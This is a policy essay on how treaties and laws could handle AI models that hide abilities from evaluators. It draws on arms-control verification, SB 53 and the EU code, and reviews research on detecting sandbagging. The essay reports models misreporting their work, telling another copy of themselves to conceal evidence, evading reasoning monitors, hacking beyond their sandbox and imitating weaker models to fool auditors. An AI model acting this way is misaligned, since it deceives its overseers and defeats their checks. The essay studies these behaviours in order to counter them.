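On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In some tests, the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will investigate the cause and build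 later models on the same base. None of these accounts gives a rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse GPT-6.1 was than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a different model got around a block on internet access during training on 20 September.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to its system card, quoted by Mowshowitz. Omitting an obstacle is a milder fault than inventing results, but it can do as much damage to someone who relies on the report.

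In the incident closest to hiding from overseers, which OpenAI reported to METR, a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such cases.

### A chain of thought that is harder to read

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it conceded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra has more control over what it writes there.

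Researchers measure how well a model can control its reasoning text by giving it a question and an instruction about that text, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 percent. Writing in lowercase conceals nothing, but OpenAI treats the test as an early warning because a model that cannot control its reasoning text on request probably cannot use it to deceive either.

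In other tests, a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answered questions about what Astra had done. It did worse than when it read Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. In several tests, though not all, the difference largely disappeared when Astra's and Sol's chains of thought were equally long. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so the danger is probably greatest in tasks that Astra can do without writing its reasoning down. Monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning were much better at catching sabotage.

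Soviet engineers could still read the missile telemetry they encrypted, but when a chain of thought becomes less informative, the developer loses the evidence too. OpenAI therefore has its own reasons to want that evidence back. The company says it is fairly confident that it did not cause the change by grading the text directly, and quite confident that Astra's design did not cause it. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a new, more efficient architecture called a looped Transformer. The experts it interviewed mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

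A less readable chain of thought also makes improvement hard to interpret. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, o3 had to record measurements that exceeded a limit, under pressure to falsify them. Between late reinforcement learning and release, the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, and remarks about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or to stop writing about oversight. METR likewise says it may become more worried if future models show far fewer faults than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

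### Is any of this deliberate?

Proving why a model behaved as it did is at least as hard as proving why a shipyard was roofed over, and there are several reasons to doubt that the results above show that the models intended to hide anything.

Many of the test settings are contrived. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in simulated environments that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, which it was. Attacking only targets it correctly judges to be fake is not very alarming, but the institute points out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly declared parts of a real environment simulated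 and then gone beyond their instructions. Engadget lists real break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one into Australia's public health insurance system, so misconduct, at least, is not confined to staged settings.

A second objection is that testers mistake what a model can do for what it tends to do. OpenAI showed that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to, and the company stresses that its findings on monitoring come largely from tests of this kind. On the whole, Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But the objection does not account for the cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring after learning only that a monitor was present, which Sol did not do. And once a model can hide things, its safety depends on its tendencies, which are harder to measure when the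 model is aware of being tested.

Role-play is another possible explanation. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about scheming machines. A prompt with a secret, a threat to the model and a review board resembles the start of one, and the model may be continuing the story. Some tests encourage this more than others. The one about falsified measurements strongly pushed the model towards a goal, while the sandbagging test gave it no role. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for cases in which o3 had adopted a villainous character and found none, though they add that they could not directly tell from its reasoning text why it misbehaved. Role-play also explains METR's results less well, because the software tasks contained no story. Even if an agent is role-playing when it falsifies real records, the records are still falsified.

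The remaining explanation is plain error. Infobae reports that an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering the alerts too. An observer who saw only the alerts going silent might have suspected sabotage. OpenAI says that for some subtle kinds of misbehaviour, a monitor that sees only actions may be unable to tell strategy from an honest mistake, or deliberate underperformance from inability. Monitoring models make mistakes too. When OpenAI's researchers reviewed one test by hand, most of the apparent failures to detect misconduct were disagreements between the monitor and the grader rather than hidden reasoning.

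The evidence for something like purpose is strongest where a model's behaviour changes with what the model stands to gain. o3's remarks changed when a high score would block its deployment, and Fable 5.2's cheating changed when the prompt mentioned a behaviour test. Error alone would not produce such a regular pattern, but a model can respond to incentives in this way without any conscious plan, much as a company's accounts can drift towards whatever its auditors check. Both results come from a few artificial tests, and they do not show how often models in ordinary use hide things for a reason.

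METR argues that outsiders need deep access to a developer's internal systems to check whether models are learning to avoid detection. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Transluce, will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal tests capture deception and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

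## Who breaks the promise when an AI system does the hiding?

Arms control treaties could bind the state that owned the weapons because missiles cannot hide themselves. When American satellites found a net over a Soviet silo in 1977, both governments assumed that people under Soviet command had put it there, and argued only about whether it mattered. An AI model, however, may give wrong answers on a test even if nobody told it to. A treaty cannot bind the model, which cannot sign anything, pay a fine or explain itself to a commission.

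Volkswagen's diesel cars offer a closer comparison. In 2015 American regulators found that the company had programmed them to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Volkswagen had broken the law, because its engineers had written the software for that purpose. The hard case for AI is a model that learns to do the same in training, when no engineer intended it and the company may not know about it.

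### State, developer or model

An agreement between governments primarily binds the state. Under the customary law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for its own organs, even when they disobey orders, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If an army laboratory trained a model that misled inspectors, the state would probably be responsible. It would not be responsible if a private company trained the same model without government direction. Governments would then have a reason to avoid directing their AI laboratories, unless the treaty also made them responsible for controlling companies.

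The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website makes governments responsible for private actors under some of its rules. Article IV forbids a government to exceed the training limits or to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed them. The ban on concealment in Article X covers only what governments do themselves and protects only NTM, so a company's model that fooled an evaluator would not violate it. But under Article IV, the treaty's agency can ask for copies of a model during a declared training run, and it can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". It does not first have to show that anyone did anything wrong.

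The developer is the second candidate, and the best placed of the three to address hiding, because it chooses the training, keeps the records and can run the test again. But companies do not sign treaties, so governments have to reach them through national law. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that French and international civil society groups launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, proposes a treaty to set common prohibitions, national laws to enforce them with penalties for companies, and an international body to check the systems.

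A rule can still describe the model's conduct. The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on harmful uses of AI by people from those on harmful things that AI systems do autonomously. Rules of the second kind often begin "No AI system should", which seems to address the model, but in practice somebody else has to measure and enforce them, as with a limit on exhaust fumes.

A developer can try to train the rule into the model. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, requires companies to tell the EU's AI Office what principles they intend a model to follow. A company could include a principle against underperforming on tests. If the model then underperformed, that would be evidence of failed training, and any broken promise would be the company's.

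### Best efforts or a guaranteed result

Lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct. A removal firm promises to deliver the piano, while a surgeon promises to operate with proper care but not that the patient will recover. The limits in arms treaties were mostly obligations of result. Under New START, a government with more than 1,550 deployed warheads was in breach however hard it had tried to stay within the limit. The promise not to interfere with satellites was similar, and governments could safely make it because they commanded nearly everyone able to blind one.

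No developer can honestly give the same guarantee about a model's behaviour on every future test. An obligation of conduct is more realistic. In cases about states that failed to control someone else, international courts have worked out what such an obligation requires, a standard usually called due diligence.

In 2007 the International Court of Justice decided Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. It held that the killings were not legally Serbia's own acts, because the Bosnian Serb forces were not Serbian state organs and Serbia had not effectively controlled the operation. But it found that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide. The court called this an obligation of conduct, which means a state has to use all means reasonably available to it but does not have to succeed. The duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious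 risk. A state cannot excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed anyway.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the same court heard Argentina's complaint that Uruguay had authorised paper-pulp mills on the river between them. It held that due diligence means adopting suitable rules and enforcing them on private operators with some vigilance. Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had breached its pollution obligations, but the court found that Uruguay had broken their river treaty by approving the mills without first informing the joint river commission. A government can therefore breach a duty to inform even when nobody can prove harm, as it could breach the concealment ban in the arms treaties.

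Deep-sea mining is the nearest match for AI, because private companies do the work and governments sponsor them. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a sponsoring state is not automatically responsible when its company breaks the rules. The state has to adopt laws, enforce them and do its utmost to make the company comply. The care required rises with the risk of the activity and can change as scientific knowledge improves. Each company also has a contract with the International Seabed Authority, so it has its own duties, which differ from the state's.

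Under a changing standard, an AI developer that ignored evaluation awareness in 2023 might have been careful enough given what was known then. A developer that ignored it after OpenAI and Apollo published their experiments in 2025 would have a much weaker excuse.

The opinion also exposed a gap: if a company causes damage it cannot fully pay for, and its state has been diligent, nobody may be liable for the rest. The chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover such damage. A similar gap would arise if an AI model hid its abilities although its developer and its government had both done everything that could reasonably be expected. Nobody would be at fault, but the test result would still be worthless, and a trust fund would not fix that. A rule therefore needs to settle what happens to the model separately from who is at fault, just as a new type of car that fails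 an emissions test cannot go on sale even if its maker was careful.

### Whose purpose counts?

Suppose a developer will restrict a model if it scores above 50 percent on a test of hacking skill. The model could score 60 but scores 35, though nobody trained it to underperform. The 1972 clause banned only "deliberate" concealment, so it would not cover a low score that nobody at the company intended. An accuser could argue that the model acted deliberately, but then a violation would depend on whether a neural network has intentions, and OpenAI researchers could not tell from o3's reasoning why it misbehaved.

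Deleting "deliberate", as the INF Treaty did, would still not cover hiding that an AI system does unprompted. Under the INF wording, neither side may "use concealment measures" that impede verification, but a government or company does not "use" an AI system's low test score if it knows nothing about it. To cover such cases, a clause has to prohibit effects that impede verification, whether or not anyone arranged them.

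One could instead keep the test of purpose and reverse the burden of proof. Article II of the If Anyone Builds It draft does something similar for training by treating any unauthorised development beyond the limits as aimed at superintelligence. A similar rule could treat every low score as deliberate until the developer explained it. Governments wrongly inferred hidden weapons from Iraq's obstruction, which is a warning against such a rule. A rule about effects lets a government act on a bad test without accusing anyone.

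### The Beijing red line, SB 53 and the EU code

In March 2024 in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issued five red lines in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first four concern systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help to design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. Under the fifth, on deception, no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four.

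The deception line does not mention intent, so a model that misleads its testers through an accident of training crosses it just as a scheming one would. The line protects regulators as well as developers, and it covers both what a model can do and what it tends to do. But it applies only to misunderstandings about the other four lines, so a model that falsified research data would not cross it.

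The words "be able to" make the line stricter than any arms treaty, because they prohibit an ability as well as an act. GPT-6 Astra can underperform undetected when instructed to. If it can also do this reliably on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, it may already be over the line, read literally. The scientists probably did not mean to ban every model that can fail a test on request, but the text allows that reading.

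The statement has no legal force. It puts the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, and proposes that countries shut out AI systems from places with weaker rules. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* names the audience for that demonstration, the domestic authorities. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Beijing statement with approval, but its own examples of forbidden AI behaviour do not include deceiving overseers. (It does list deceiving users into thinking that they are talking to a human.)

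*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, goes further and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban training. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", one of which is a model deceiving its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has set up. The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

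Several conditions narrow the definition:

- The deception has to occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Deception in an experiment set up to provoke sandbagging would not count. Unprompted sandbagging in an ordinary biology test might, because that test is meant to measure knowledge of biology.
- It has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether the risk has risen.
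- The model has to deceive the developer. If it misled only an outside evaluator or a government laboratory, the definition would not clearly apply.
- The phrase "to subvert" suggests a purpose, this time the model's. A developer that preferred not to report could call the conduct an error.

The case of the model that tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence might qualify as a reportable incident if it happened in ordinary work and the risk was great enough. Outsiders will not easily learn of such reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. However, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in January 2027.

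Under SB 53, the model's deception is not itself a violation by anyone. The developer breaks the law if it fails to report, and a large developer risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that reasonably believed a sandbagged score would therefore not violate this ban by publishing it.

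*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that California's SB 53 deliberately trusts companies to design their own safeguards while trying to generate evidence for later laws. The report's title is a slogan Ronald Reagan liked to repeat to Mikhail Gorbachev. The report recommends that California strengthen outside assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

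The reporting duty starts only with discovery, though, so a developer that does not look for deception will have little to report. SB 53 partly covers this by requiring large developers to publish how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, and to follow what they publish. In August 2026 OpenAI asked for an explicit duty to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. But the monitoring OpenAI described would look for models that break through other organisations' security, the problem it had just had with Hugging Face, and not necessarily for models that mislead OpenAI.

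The EU code is the most detailed of the three texts. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But the AI Act already requires companies to evaluate their most advanced models, and the code is one way to show that they have. Most of the code's commitments are obligations of conduct, with phrases such as "at least state-of-the-art" and "best efforts". Apollo Research (2026) points out that an appendix on testing methods lists sandbagging as something to guard against, and warns that evaluation awareness could undermine the assessments the Act requires.

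Under the code, companies have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. One reason is "under-elicitation", meaning a test that draws out less than the model can do, whether because the model held back or because the testers did a poor job. If the limit were 50 percent and the margin 10 points (both invented), a company would have to treat a score of 42 as too high. But a model that can score 60 and scores 35 would still pass. Nobody yet knows how large a margin would have to be to catch most sandbagging, and a very large one would restrict many harmless models.

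The code also protects evaluators, which makes it the closest of the three to a non-interference clause. After a model's release, companies must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and any chains of thought. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, and may not train models on the tests without permission. Before release, evaluators should also get access to the model's internal signals, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company may skip the outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts.

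| Text | Whose conduct it describes | Does purpose matter? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, Article XII | The state's | Yes, the state's | The state |
| IDAIS, Beijing red line | The model's | No | Developers, who should show that their systems will not cross the line |
| State of California, SB 53 | The model's | Apparently, the model's | The developer, which has to report |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | The developer's | Not for the safety margin | The developer, which has to test well, leave a margin and admit evaluators |

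### Is an unreadable chain of thought like encrypted telemetry?

Missiles broadcast telemetry for their own engineers, and the other side listened in. A chain of thought is also a by-product that overseers can use. It can show why a model gave an answer, much as telemetry could reveal a throw-weight that photographs did not show. In both cases, the observed side can cut off the evidence through a technical choice. The analogy seems to be new, so it is untested and not part of any legal proposal.

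The treaty analogy works best where a company can read an AI system's reasoning and outsiders cannot. Several companies show users only a summary of the chain of thought, partly so that rivals cannot train on the full text. This resembles encrypting missile-test data, since the owner has the data and withholds it for reasons that may be innocent. START I remedied this by making each side hand over its tapes after a missile test, and the EU code similarly makes companies give evaluators the chains of thought. An AI agreement could also copy START I's quota of encrypted tests and let a developer withhold the reasoning from a few evaluations a year.

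The analogy fails when the developer cannot read the model's reasoning either. If a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, the developer has no key to hand over, and perhaps nobody decided that this should happen. A ban on encryption like START I's would not apply, because no one has encrypted anything. Regulators could restrict only the choices that lead models to reason this way, such as a new model design or a training method that rewards certain kinds of reasoning text.

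Readable reasoning is also weaker evidence than readable telemetry. An accelerometer's reading depends on the missile's acceleration, and grading a flight does not bias the instrument's later readings. Training, however, shapes a model's chain of thought along with everything else it writes. The EU code accordingly lists "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" as something developers might prevent by filtering training data. Missing information is also harder to detect in reasoning. A radio operator can usually tell that a channel carries encrypted data, but reasoning that leaves out the important step looks like ordinary prose. Negotiators could count encrypted missile tests and cap them at eleven, but they have no comparable way to count omissions from reasoning.

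Under START I, a side that stopped measuring something on its own missiles lost that data too, which gave it a reason to keep measuring. That incentive is weaker for AI. A developer that moves reasoning out of the text loses some ability to monitor the model, but the model may run faster, cost less and work just as well. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that policymakers ensure model reasoning stays human-readable. That would go beyond START I, which never required either side to install particular instruments.

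### An illustrative clause

No government or organisation has proposed the following clause. It combines ideas from the treaties and laws above to show what a non-interference clause for AI tests might look like between governments.

1. This article protects evaluations that the Commission has listed, the tools that evaluators use in them, and the records on which they rely, including any reasoning text that a model writes.
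2. No party or developer shall disable or falsify those tools, or train a model on a listed evaluation without the evaluator's permission.
3. (a) No party or developer shall take a measure that impedes a listed evaluation, whatever its purpose. (b) If a model's own conduct impedes a listed evaluation, the developer shall report this to its government within 15 days of discovering it, and shall not release the model or expand its use until a listed evaluation gives a reliable result. A report is not an admission of breach. (c) Developers shall search for such conduct with the best methods reasonably available.
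4. Paragraph 3 does not apply to protection against theft, to safeguards that make a model refuse requests, or to a model's recognition of a test where its conduct stays the same. A developer whose new model design leaves evaluators with less evidence than before shall give them equivalent evidence by other means.
5. Up to six times a year, on request, a developer shall give evaluators the version of the model in ordinary use, the version with the fewest safeguards, the unedited reasoning text, and anonymised records of similar tasks in ordinary use.
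6. A Commission of the parties shall consider questions about compliance, including unintended interference and unintended impeding. A party shall acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days.
7. Each party shall adopt laws that apply this article to developers in its jurisdiction, and shall enforce them with due diligence.

Paragraph 3 divides the single promise in the 1972 clause into three parts. Part (a) is an obligation of result covering what people do. Part (b) attaches a consequence to the model's behaviour without blaming anyone. Part (c) is an obligation of conduct, meant to stop developers from avoiding part (b) by not looking for that behaviour. The 15 days come from SB 53, the two deadlines in paragraph 6 from the dispute article of the If Anyone Builds It draft, and the six requests from the INF Treaty's displays of missiles. The US-Soviet commission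 already had unintended impeding of verification on its agenda under SALT II.

Companies would object to the hold in part (b), with some reason, because a badly designed test could delay a product worth billions. Each government would enforce the clause on its own companies, so foreign governments could not impose the hold directly. But national enforcement is also the clause's main weakness. A government that wanted its companies to win a race could accept doubtful results, and the other parties could only raise the matter in the Commission.

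### Four cases

| Case | 1972 wording, extended to AI tests | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model to mask its reasoning | Breach if the accuser can prove the purpose | Breach by the developer |
| A model underperforms with nobody prompting it | No breach | No breach at first, but a report and a hold on release |
| A model notices the test and behaves the same | No breach | No breach and no hold |
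| The evaluator's tool fails | No breach | No breach; the Commission can look into it |

A developer that trains a model to mask its reasoning in order to pass a test breaks the promise under either version. More likely, a company would dislike the alarming things its model writes and train it to stop. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating largely taught it to cheat without mentioning it. If the company's aim was to make the product more pleasant, the 1972 wording would excuse it. It would still breach paragraph 3(a), and the published finding would make it hard for the company to claim it had no warning.

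A new design that needs less written reasoning is harder to judge. Paragraph 4 would let the company use it if evaluators got equivalent evidence, perhaps from the model's internal signals. If nobody could yet extract such evidence, the clause would in effect ban the design. Companies would probably oppose this sentence of paragraph 4 more strongly than any other. The government would be in breach only if it had ordered the masking, or had failed to adopt and enforce the law.

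In the second case, the model that can score 60 percent scores 35. If the developer finds signs of this, it has to report them and hold the model back. The developer breaks the clause if it releases the model anyway or never looked for signs. If it searched with the best available methods and found nothing, it has done nothing wrong, and the model goes on sale with a false score. No wording of the clause can prevent this, since nobody knows there is anything to report.

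The hold could also last indefinitely if no test gave a reliable result. To avoid this, negotiators could borrow START I's rule of counting closed missile canisters as full. The developer could then release the model, but only under the restrictions for a model that had scored above the limit. A model would gain nothing by underperforming, and the developer would have a reason to find out what it could do.

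A model that notices a test and behaves the same has not concealed anything. Soviet crews could work out when an American satellite would pass overhead without committing a violation, but rolling out a camouflage net before it arrived would have been one. Banning models from recognising tests would also do harm, because the easiest way to comply would be to train them to stop mentioning tests. Evaluators would lose those remarks, and the models might still recognise tests.

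Someone still has to establish that the model behaves the same way outside the test, so paragraph 5 gives evaluators records from ordinary use. Read literally, paragraph 3(b) would hold back the models in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison because they behaved worse in the test than in real use and so looked more dangerous than they are. Negotiators would probably want to limit paragraph 3(b) to results that make a model look safer or less capable than it is, although it may not be obvious in which direction an unreliable test is wrong.

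When the evaluator's tool fails, the cause matters. If the tool simply crashed, the evaluator has to repair it and no one owes an explanation. If a change to the developer's software broke it, that is unintended interference, which the ABM Treaty also referred to a commission. If the model exploited a bug in the tool, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, its conduct has impeded the evaluation and paragraph 3(b) applies, even though a better tool would have prevented the exploit.

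An evaluator may prefer the last explanation because it is less embarrassing than a crash. In 1975, American analysts suspected that Soviet lasers were dazzling their satellites, and a mistaken accusation would have lost some diplomatic goodwill. Under the illustrative clause, a mistaken accusation would stop a company from releasing its model, so the developer should be able to ask the Commission to examine the evaluator's tool as well as the model.

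## How could inspectors tell hiding from an honest failure?

The evidence that exposed Iran's hidden work usually came from sources that Iran did not control, such as exiles, a foreign supplier and swipe samples. A low score on an AI test, however, comes from the model under suspicion. To find out whether the model really lacks the ability, an inspector needs evidence that the model cannot influence. If the developer may be involved, the evidence must also be beyond the developer's influence.

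Arms inspectors could often rely on physics. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which the INF Treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted, and any trained expert could check the reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent yet. Researchers can study the signals inside a model, but experts do not agree that the results are conclusive.

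### Evidence that the model does not control

The table gives a rough judgement of who could distort each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Could the model distort it? | Could the developer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by outside evaluators | Yes, if it recognises the test | Yes, by supplying a different version of the model |
| Signals inside the model | Perhaps, though it probably has less control over them than over its answers | Yes, by limiting access |
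| Logs of real use | Less easily, because it sees fewer signs of a test | Yes, if it keeps the logs |
| Whistleblowers | No | Partly, by threatening staff or telling few of them |

Whistleblowers are most useful when the developer is doing the hiding. Engineers who had trained a model to fail a test would know about it, and one of them might talk. If the model learned to fail the test during training and nobody noticed, a whistleblower would have nothing to reveal.

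The developer normally keeps the logs of real use, but a government that uses a model has its own logs. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised tasks from records of their colleagues' everyday programming with Claude and reran them in a test set-up. If the model suspects a test only in the rerun, something in the set-up is revealing it. If the task itself arouses suspicion, the model would probably be just as suspicious in ordinary use, so the test still represents ordinary use fairly well.

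Comparing how a model reasons in tests and in real use can show how unrepresentative a test is. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports reasoning about graders and tests, which it calls metagaming, in 62 to 76 percent of samples from alignment tests and 0.12 percent of samples from real use. In simulations of real use, rates of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model called Beam mentioned being tested about as often in its safety evaluations as in real use, except in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards.

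### Audits of models built to underperform

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the most direct experiment on sandbagging, a contest run mostly at AISI. A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password, which let the organisers prove that the models had the ability. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd, harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had 160 hours of staff time to study them without training them, then 80 more hours in which it could also train them.

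After the first phase, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90 percent confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging. It also said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two models that were sandbagging. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked honest. The honest models had odd habits that looked like evidence of something hidden.

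In the second phase, the blue team caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but it dropped its correct suspicion of the other underperformer. It ended up judging two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than the average result from tossing a coin.

Training on a single correct worked answer from the test restored full performance in both underperforming models. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. According to the AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the method is also hard to apply to open-ended tasks, where nobody can easily demonstrate a perfect answer, and outside evaluators do not always have permission to train the models they test.

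These results come from one blue team and a few models, so they don't give reliable error rates. The models also differed from one that learns to sandbag by itself. Such a model would be easier to catch if it reasoned about sandbagging in its chain of thought, and harder if it resisted attempts to draw out its abilities. Auditors have done better with other kinds of hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) cites an earlier game in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective.

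Some researchers look for signs of hiding in the pattern of a model's errors. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) proposes comparing a low-scoring model with a smaller, naturally weaker one from the same family. If the low-scoring model is honestly weak, it should fail mainly on the hard questions and make the same kinds of mistakes as the smaller model. This approach may miss a model trained to produce a weaker model's mistakes, as the red team had trained Cedar to do.

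*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from human exams to 192 models' answers on safety tests. It estimates a difficulty *b* for each question, a discrimination *a* (how sharply the question separates strong from weak models), and an ability *θ* for each model. The chance that a model gives the safe answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). For example, if two questions have a discrimination of 1.5, a model with an ability of 1 should pass one of difficulty −1 about 95 percent of the time and one of difficulty 3 about 5 percent of the time. The chance that it fails the easy one and passes the hard one is about 0.2 percent. One such pair proves little, but many in a long test would be suspicious.

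Researchers tested the method by telling models that they were being evaluated and should act as cautiously as possible, so the models were pretending to be safer than they were, not weaker. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of ordinary models, the method caught 90 to 97 percent of runs in which a model was extra cautious only on some questions. It caught only 35 percent of runs in which the model was extra cautious throughout, because such a model looks like a naturally cautious one. A second check, which compared the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate, caught most of the runs the first had missed. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97 percent of runs of all kinds.

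That is much better than the blue team's result, but the task was easier. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used prompts rather than training to make the models pretend, and they say their experiments do not show whether the method would catch a model trained to evade it. They also give no false-alarm rate for the two checks combined. That rate must be at least 10 percent if either check can raise a flag. The second check fails if the model was already pretending when the earlier estimate was recorded.

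A score far below chance on a multiple-choice test would suggest that a model knows the answers and is avoiding them. On a test of 100 questions with five options each, a model that guesses at random should get about 20 right, and it will get eight or fewer only about once in a thousand attempts. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), researchers told small models to underperform, but the models did not score this far below chance. One of them shifted its answers towards a particular option, whatever the question was. More capable models might avoid the correct answers, but the experiment did not include any.

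Asking the model is no better. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models that nobody had trained to sandbag. One Llama model falsely confessed on three of the questions and a smaller one on six, while three models from other families never did. Auditors who know that something may be hidden also tend to report finding it, even when nothing is there. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) had an automated auditor look for a secret habit in an ordinary model that had none. Under two different prompts, the auditor correctly found nothing only about half of the time.

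### What is a flag worth?

False alarms matter most when few models are hiding anything. Suppose that 5 percent of models conceal an ability, and that a test flags 80 percent of those models and 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 40 of the 50 that conceal an ability and 95 of the 950 that don't. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30 percent, are concealing anything.

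| Result | Concealers, out of 50 | Honest models, out of 950 | Chance that the model conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two flags from independent tests | 32 | 9 or 10 | 77% |
| Two flags from fully correlated tests | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| No flag from two independent tests | 2 | About 770 | 0.3% |
| No flag from two independent tests, but concealers can defeat both | 50 | About 770 | 6% |

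A flag is eight times as likely for a concealer as for an honest model, so it multiplies the odds of concealment by eight. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 8 to 19 after one flag, and reach 64 to 19 after a second, independent flag. If the second test flags exactly the same models as the first, the odds stay at 8 to 19.

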